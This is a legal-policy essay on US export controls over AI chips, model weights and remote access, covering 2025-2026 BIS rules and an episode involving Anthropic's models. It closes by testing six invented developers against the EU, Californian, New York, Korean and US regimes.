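Foreign direct product rules extend US export controls to items made abroad with American technology. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but a factory in Taiwan makes it. The rule for advanced chips covers the H100 if either the chip or the factory's main equipment is the direct product of listed US technology or software. The chip must also be powerful enough, which BIS measures mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP combines a chip's peak speed with the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold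 is 4,800, and the H100 scores 15,832. The same rule can cover a chip that a Chinese company designs, because most advanced chip factories depend on American equipment or software.

### The 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, under the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose to control weights because other parts of a model are easier to copy or rebuild. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips, but a thief can send stolen weights anywhere instantly, and anyone who has them can more easily remove the model's safeguards.

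Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. An exception would have covered recipients with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, if they took specified security measures. For almost all other recipients, including companies from Singapore, BIS would have applied a presumption of denial.

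Published weights were exempt. A firm could also train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations and sometimes more, without making the result subject to export controls. The rule exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one, so if a laboratory had published a model whose abilities would normally take 5 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would have become exempt.

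A developer therefore needed a licence to share its weights with a single business partner but not to publish them. BIS defended the exemption by saying that it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption also let a foreign laboratory easily avoid the control by publishing its weights, if it could afford to give its model away.

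### Weights trained abroad on controlled chips

The Diffusion Rule covered foreign models through a second foreign direct product rule. Weights produced in a foreign data centre were subject to the EAR if they met the 4E091 definition and the developer had trained them on advanced chips that were also subject to the EAR. In effect, BIS treated the data centre as a factory, the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product. The rule could therefore cover a model that a laboratory in Hangzhou trained on chips made in a Taiwanese factory with the help of US software. Fine-tuning the model later on other hardware would not have removed it from the EAR's scope.

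Suppose the Hangzhou laboratory had trained a closed model this way with 2 × 10^26 operations and then sold a copy of the weights to another Chinese company, in Shanghai, with no American taking part. The weights would never have left China, but the laboratory would still have needed a US licence, because the requirement covered transfers within a country as well as shipments between countries. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The laboratory would not have needed a licence to keep the weights for its own use, because that involves no transfer.

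BIS argued that weights made abroad with American technology are as dangerous as weights made at home. That is a reasonable policy argument, but it is disputed whether international law lets a country control foreign goods because they were made with its technology. The rule would have been even harder to enforce than to justify, because a file copied from Hangzhou to Shanghai doesn't go through US customs or any other. BIS would have depended on intelligence, a public announcement or an informer to learn of the sale.

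On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, so foreign developers had to rely on a promise that officials could withdraw. BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The foreign direct product rule for weights depended on that classification, so that rule no longer covers anything.

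### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Diffusion Rule restricted copies of a model's weights but explicitly allowed people to use the model through an app or API. In June 2026, the Trump administration also restricted this use.

Early that month, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's statement in MLex (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around the safeguards. Officials feared that foreigners could use the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already public.

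On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. According to Lawfare, BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally involves. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model, or to release it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

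Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, lost access while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Two weeks later, in a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this letter did not ease the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the decision on X.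 Anthropic gradually restored Fable 5 worldwide but at first supplied Mythos 5 only to American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The June letter was based on the view that giving her access still releases the model to her. No court has ruled on this view.

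The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might go to foreign military intelligence. Neither power fits the letter well. Section 744.22 concerns specified countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians. Both powers also apply only to exports or similar acts, so citing them does not establish that answering a prompt is such an act.

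BIS had long taken the opposite view of cloud services, which makes the government's position harder to defend. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside the regulations if the user received no technology or source code. It explained that a company renting out computing power was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology alone is not a release. A Fable user sees text on a screen and never receives the weights, the architecture or the source code.

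The risk of distillation is a poor reason for Commerce to treat one question from a Toronto lawyer as a transfer of the model. A user can extract much of a model's ability by training another model on large numbers of its answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Similarly, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet under the regulations, giving a foreigner object code in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation could still support a control on customers who try it.

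Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. This argument works for some answers. If a model explained to a foreign engineer how to build a missile part on the control list, the explanation could need a licence, just as it could if a person had written it. But the June letter restricted two whole models without identifying any listed item that their answers would help someone make.

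The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exemption for widely available software. This argument is less convincing because Anthropic had not published the weights. It would also be awkward for Anthropic to argue both that customers receive no software when they use Fable 5 and that it has distributed the software to the public.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

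On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to set the directive aside. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also relied on a limit in US sanctions law that protects books, films and other "informational materials", which it says include Fable 5 and its answers.

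Legion would also have faced a procedural obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that BIS acted wholly outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it reasoned badly.

Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court therefore never ruled on the merits of BIS's theory, and nothing prevents BIS from sending another developer a similar letter.

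BIS could send such a letter to a foreign company. If the Singapore company runs its model on rented servers in New York, the copy there is an item located in the United States, and BIS could require the company to get a licence before moving it abroad. On the theory behind the June letter, the company would also need a licence to answer prompts from customers in France. If it served those customers from Singapore, that theory alone would not justify requiring a licence, because BIS would first have to show that a model trained and kept abroad is subject to the EAR.

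### The November 2026 rule on data centres

US controls matter to most foreign developers because of chips. A company in China could not freely buy the most advanced chips, but it could rent them in a third country. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand shifted to data centres there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against such rentals on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later.

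The new section 744.24 applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these items needs a licence if they know the items will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

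The location of the customer's office makes no difference. If the Singapore company had a parent in Hangzhou, it would count as Chinese even when it rented chips in Singapore. BIS also adds together the computing that all the covered companies receive, so ten Chinese start-ups that each rented 100 H100s in the same Malaysian facility would exceed the threshold, although none of them could train a large model with its own 100 chips.

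A data centre can need a licence without buying or selling anything. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s from a Taiwanese server maker for local customers and later rented 1,000 of them to the Hangzhou laboratory. BIS regards that change as a transfer within Malaysia, so the operator needs a licence even though it has never dealt with an American company. BIS will decide applications case by case. A notable exception covers computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

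"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of prohibited use. Under the rule, a chip supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement can also apply when a data centre serves a permitted company that in turn trains or supplies models for a Chinese one. On that reading, a truly Singaporean developer could bring its data centre under the requirement by devoting a large cluster to work for a Shanghai bank.

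The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips in an Oregon data centre. The Hangzhou laboratory may therefore be able to rent more computing power without a licence in the United States than in Malaysia. This makes some sense if BIS finds American data centres easier to monitor, but the new rule itself does not require the Oregon operator to check who its customers are.

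### Buying the chips

The November rule also affects the Singapore company's own purchases. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American developer's subsidiary in Singapore can therefore get the same chips more easily than a local rival.

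Rules on direct sales to China, by contrast, have loosened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A laboratory in Hangzhou might therefore obtain a licence to own some chips but lose access to better ones it had rented abroad.

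### How much training the threshold allows

A cluster at the threshold of 12 million TPP is far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, and dividing 12 million by 16 gives the cluster a peak speed of 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second.

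In practice, chips are often idle until data arrives. If they achieve 40% of peak speed, the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 operations a second and needs about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or roughly ten and a half years of continuous running, to reach 10^26. At the 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its guidelines, it would take about eight and a half years. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers at 40% would take just over five years, half as long as with 16-bit numbers. To finish in 90 days with 16-bit numbers at 40%, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, roughly 43 times the limit.

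The same cluster could still train smaller models. On the 40% assumption, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over a year, and it could repeat the training run behind DeepSeek's R1, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, in under four months. BIS has therefore set its limit low enough to restrict many models that California, New York and Illinois do not regulate. The Diffusion Rule was looser, letting a single customer in most countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

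A laboratory that rented just under the limit in each of forty or so data centres would probably still exceed it if it used them all for a single training run. BIS adds up computing across "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Facilities that train one model together would fit that description well. The laboratory would have a better chance of staying below the limit if it ran separate, unconnected projects in each data centre.

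### Doubts about BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control exports, reexports and transfers of items, but it does not mention renting out computing power. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS had authority to impose every part of the November rule, and the answer seems to depend on what happens to the chips.

If a supplier sells chips to a Malaysian data centre knowing that the operator will rent them to the Hangzhou laboratory, BIS's legal authority over the sale is fairly secure. The chips cross a border, and export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods.

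The case is harder to decide when the chips are already in Malaysia and the operator takes on a new Chinese customer. BIS can point out that the Act itself defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. The operator could answer that it still owns the chips and uses them to rent out computing. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

BIS's licence requirement is hardest to justify for arrangements that have not changed. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Nothing is shipped and nobody's use changes, so it is unclear what the licence would permit. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition involved.

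BIS says that some of these arrangements were illegal from the start. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has restricted exports of advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now reads this as covering chips in a third country if such a company uses more than half of the data centre's computing, and it invites violators to report themselves. But the 2023 text did not mention rented computing, and BIS's advisory opinions suggested that such services were unrestricted. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. A data centre that relied on BIS's published advice would have a sympathetic case, at least against punishment for past conduct.

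Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act to give BIS clearer power to regulate remote access to controlled items, including chips that customers use through the cloud. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the November rule, and, like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it. Opponents of the June letter and of the November rule argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

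Courts are usually wary of inferring much from a bill that did not pass, since its sponsors may only have wanted to remove doubt. BIS's lobbying for the bill is more damaging to the argument that it already has the authority, because it apparently thought it needed the bill to get it. If Congress passes the bill, the rules on rented chips will have a much firmer legal basis. The bill is less certain to cover answers from a model, because BIS would still have to establish that the model is a controlled item.

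### What still reaches a model trained abroad

The November rule tightened the controls on training chips and removed the control specific to model weights. The table below shows how this affects closed models, depending on where they are trained or used.

| Facts | US control that applies | Does it attach to the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore-owned developer buys advanced chips for use in Singapore | The supplier needs a licence | No |
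| A Chinese-owned developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | The chip supplier or data centre needs a licence | No |
| A foreign developer trains on servers in Oregon and copies the weights home | The copying is an export, but usually needs no licence | Yes |
| A foreign developer trains abroad and runs the model in New York | The New York copy is subject to the EAR, but usually needs no licence | Only to that copy |
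| A foreign developer trains the model abroad and keeps it there | Normally none | No |

Exporting model weights usually requires no licence, but one can still be required under embargoes, under restrictions on certain users and uses, such as weapons programmes and military intelligence, or under another is-informed letter. A developer in Oregon could normally copy its weights to Singapore without a licence, but not to Iran.

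A breach of the chip rules does not by itself bring a model trained on the chips under US export controls. If the Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to the Hangzhou laboratory without a licence, the data centre breaches the rules. The laboratory may also be in breach, because the regulations forbid anyone to use a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. But the laboratory can still sell the finished weights in Shanghai, since no US rule now treats them as the product of the chips.

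Separate foreign direct product rules still cover certain items made for or by particular companies on the Entity List, and it is somewhat uncertain whether they cover model weights. BIS could argue that one of them does because a data centre is a kind of factory. That argument would be strained, and BIS wrote a special rule for weights in 2025, which suggests it did not think the older rules were enough.

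A foreign developer that builds on a closed American model is in a different position from one that trains its own, because the weights it receives are American in origin and remain subject to the EAR abroad. If a Singapore company sent such weights on to Vietnam, that would be a reexport, though with 4E091 gone it would normally not need a licence for this either. But if BIS sent the American supplier a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, the supplier might have to stop sending new versions, and BIS could inform the Singapore company that it too needs a licence before passing on the copy it already has.

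## Six developers tested against each law

The six developers below are invented. Each is a commercial company that trains and runs its model in its home city unless the description gives another place.

- Company A, in Singapore, trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has revenue of $2 billion and sells API access worldwide.
- Company B is Company A with different customers. It blocks users in the EU and the United States, but a recruitment firm in India uses its model to rank job applicants for an employer in Paris.
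- Company C, in Shenzhen, trained its model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights on a public website. The table tests it with and without a licence that excludes the EU.
- Company D, in Abu Dhabi, trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations on US-designed chips. Only its own staff in Abu Dhabi use the model, and nothing made with it leaves the company.
- Company E, in San Francisco, has a Norwegian subsidiary that trained a model in Norway with 4 × 10^26 operations. Only staff in California use it.
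- Company F, in Toronto, trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It has revenue of $50 million and sells the model in the EU and New York.

"Covered" means the company has at least one duty under the law. "Disputed" means a court could reasonably decide either way, or that the literal wording covers the company but a court would probably read it more narrowly. In the last column, "covered" means that supplying the company with advanced chips or transferring its weights requires a US licence. The results for New York's act show its coverage once it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

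| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Singapore, sells worldwide | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered (chips) |
| B: Singapore, blocks EU and US users | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Covered | Covered (chips) |
| C: Shenzhen, open weights | Covered | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Covered (chips) |
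| C with a licence that excludes the EU | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Covered (chips) |
| D: Abu Dhabi, internal use | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Covered (chips) |
| E: San Francisco, trained in Norway | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| F: Toronto, smaller model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

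The disputes over SB 53 all come from its lack of a territorial clause. New York's clause leaves a dispute only over open weights.

### Company A: worldwide sales

All four AI laws cover Company A because it sells to customers in each jurisdiction. If it had sold only in Singapore from the start, the EU, New York and Korean laws would not cover it. SB 53's coverage would be disputed, because the company would still meet the act's definitions.

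Company A's Korean duties depend on what it sells. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the duties to notify users and label output fall on whoever provides the finished product or service. If Company A sells only API access, its Korean customers have those duties. Company A's main duty would then be the safety duty for the largest systems, which it could contest by arguing that its model is no longer state of the art.

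If the safety duty applies, Company A must tell the Korean ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. An initial response report is due within seven days and a resolution report within 15. A company that planned its procedures around New York's 72-hour limit would miss the first deadline. If Company A has no office in Korea, it also needs a representative there, because its revenue is well above 1 trillion won.

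Because of the company's location, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to it in Singapore. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a short exception for qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November and arrive by 21 December.

If Company A rents its servers and Chinese companies use a large share of its API, the operator of those servers may also need a licence under the data-centre rule.

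### Company B: blocked users and an Indian customer

Company B has no duties under the EU AI Act because only the rankings reach Paris. The Act instead covers the Indian firm because it uses an AI system whose output the employer uses in the Union. The firm's high-risk duties for recruitment begin in December 2027.

The result would reverse if the Indian firm sold the Paris employer its ranking software with the model inside, unless Company B had clearly excluded the Union. Company B should also forbid such sales in its contracts, because an Indian customer cannot tell from a block on European users whether it may sell a product in Europe.

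If Company B supplied the ranking tool itself and not just API access, it might count as the provider of the AI system, so the result would be disputed.

Company B blocks users in the United States, so it lacks the link to New York that the state's act requires. It still meets SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, but a court would probably exclude it because it has no customers, staff or servers in California. The block doesn't change the company's position in South Korea, where it still sells its model, or the licences its chip suppliers need.

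### Company C: open weights from Shenzhen

Company C's results under all four AI laws depend on its public download page. If the licence does not exclude the EU, publishing the weights on that page places the model on the Union market. The model was trained with far more than 10^25 operations, so the company cannot rely on the open-source exemption and needs a representative in the Union.

If the licence excludes the EU, coverage is disputed, because the company forbids European use but still lets Europeans download the files. The company risks little by trying the exclusion, because it has no open-source exemption to lose.

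The most useful change would be to require an account for each download and refuse applicants from the places the company wants to avoid. Combined with the licence, this should take the company outside the EU, New York and Korean laws, if it does not supply those markets another way. Whether SB 53 applies would remain disputed, as it is for Company B.

Under the two state laws, the dispute is whether making weights available to everyone is enough of a link to California or New York. The answer matters less if the company and its affiliates had revenue of $500 million or less, because the company would need no safety framework and face no civil penalties.

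Whether Korean law covers Company C depends on how courts treat indirect effects. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that Article 4 may cover a foreign company that affects the Korean market only indirectly, for example through AI-driven analytics. On that reading, the law could cover Company C once Korean firms built products on its weights. Courts would be less likely to reach that result if they followed the Korean Supreme Court's competition case, which required a direct effect.

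Eichen adds that a firm can become responsible for the safety duty if it substantially modifies the largest type of system. A Korean firm that adapted Company C's model could therefore take on the duty itself.

The export result depends on where the company is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere outside the United States, unless an exception applies. The requirement also covers the company's foreign subsidiaries, so opening an office in Dublin would not avoid it.

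Company C could rent computing power abroad and stay below the limit in the data-centre rule, but a cluster at that limit, running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed, would take almost 16 years to repeat the company's training run.

### Company D: internal use in Abu Dhabi

Company D is outside the EU, New York and Korean laws because nobody in those places uses its model or anything made with it. As with Company B, SB 53's wording covers the company, but a court would probably exclude it.

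The EU result would reverse if Company D started a translation service for European customers and sent every document to the model. Customers would never have direct access to the model, but the European Commission would treat it as placed on the market because the service could not run without it. If Company D offered a similar service in Korea, the Korean law would probably cover the company because it would be providing an AI service to Korean users. If it offered one in New York, coverage under the state's act would depend on whether the model was "operating" or "deployed" there when customers received only translations.

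Company D's chips need a licence regardless of who uses the model. Before the November rule, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The United Arab Emirates joined those countries in 2023. The licence does not cover the model's weights.

If Company D had a parent in Shenzhen, it would also face the stricter requirements for Chinese companies, even if it built its next data centre in Norway.

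### Company E: trained in Norway, used in California

SB 53 covers Company E because its staff use the model in California. It is less clear which company in the group has the duties, though the Norwegian subsidiary is the more natural frontier developer because it trained the model. In AGORA's copy of the act, the word "affiliate" matters only for adding up revenue, so a parent does not become a developer merely by owning one. But if engineers in San Francisco designed and directed the training run, the state could argue that the parent trained the model too.

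This matters to the parent's safety staff because the parent could argue that the act's whistleblower rules bind only the subsidiary. A court might reject that argument because the act requires courts to construe it liberally, but the text does not settle the point.

If the group has revenue of $500 million or less, the developer does not have to send California summaries of internal-use risks, but it must still report critical incidents.

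Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of the EU's market law as a member of the European Economic Area. Even if the AI Act applied in Norway exactly as it does in France, training a model there would not bring the group under the Act, because the group neither supplies nor uses the finished model in Europe.

If the staff who use the model moved from San Francisco to an office in Paris, the EU and California results would largely swap. The Act would probably cover the model as one put to use in the Union, subject to the objection based on Article 2(1)(a). Whether SB 53 applies would be disputed, since a California headquarters may not be enough by itself.

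The subsidiary's chips normally need no US licence, because Norway is not a restricted country and the ultimate parent is American. Sending the weights to California is an import. A letter like the one to Anthropic in June 2026 could immediately change how export rules apply. If Company E received one and ran its model on servers in California, its Norwegian engineers could lose access to the model they had trained.

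### Company F: a smaller model from Toronto

Company F used three times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations to train its model, so the Act presumes systemic risk. But the model falls below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York acts, so neither applies, even though the company has customers in New York.

If Company F used more than 7 × 10^25 further operations to train the same model, New York's act would cover it. With revenue of $50 million, it would have only the lighter duties of a smaller developer. Whether SB 53 also covered it would be disputed, because the company has no Californian customers.

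In the EU, Company F could be fined up to €15 million, more than a quarter of its annual revenue, while Company A could be fined up to 3% of its turnover, about $60 million. Even if Company F rebutted the presumption of systemic risk, it would still have the basic duties of a model provider.

Company F has no Korean users, so Korea's law does not cover it. Suppliers normally need no licence to send chips to Toronto, but *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) notes that suppliers shipping without a licence must now warn the buyer about later changes of use. Company F would need BIS's permission to rent a large amount of its computing power to Chinese companies.

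### Mistakes the cases expose

The location of a developer's servers does not decide which laws apply. Company A would have the same duties in the EU, California and South Korea if it moved its servers to Toronto. Company E has duties in California even though it trained its model in Norway.

Server location matters under New York's act and the export rules. If Company B answered its Indian customers' requests from rented servers in Manhattan, New York's act would cover it even though it blocks American users. Company A could probably avoid the new chip licence requirement by building its next data centre in Norway instead of Singapore.

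Confusing an AI system with the model inside it can make a law seem to cover too few companies or too many. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) summarises the EU AI Act as applying if an AI system is used in the EU. That summary would wrongly exclude the Indian recruitment firm, which uses its system in India and sends only the rankings to Paris. If the firm's lawyers recognised that it was covered, they might wrongly assume that Company B was too.

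Company F could make the opposite mistake. If its product is a writing assistant, its lawyers may correctly conclude that the system is not high-risk and fail to check the model inside it, which is still subject to the heavier duties that come with systemic risk.

Geoblocking also leaves it uncertain whether a law covers a developer. Company B blocks European users, but no contract term stops its customers from selling products in Europe. Company C's licence forbids European use, but its website lets Europeans download the weights. A convincing exclusion would need both a block and a contractual restriction, and each company has only one. Company B's block also does not cover South Korea.

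Developers can also forget to account for their affiliates. If Company C's parent owned a supermarket chain with $600 million in revenue, Company C would be a large frontier developer even if it earned nothing itself. If a Shenzhen group bought Company F, California's and New York's acts still would not cover Company F, because its model would be too small. But because the company would then have a Chinese ultimate parent, its suppliers would need a US licence to send advanced chips to Toronto.
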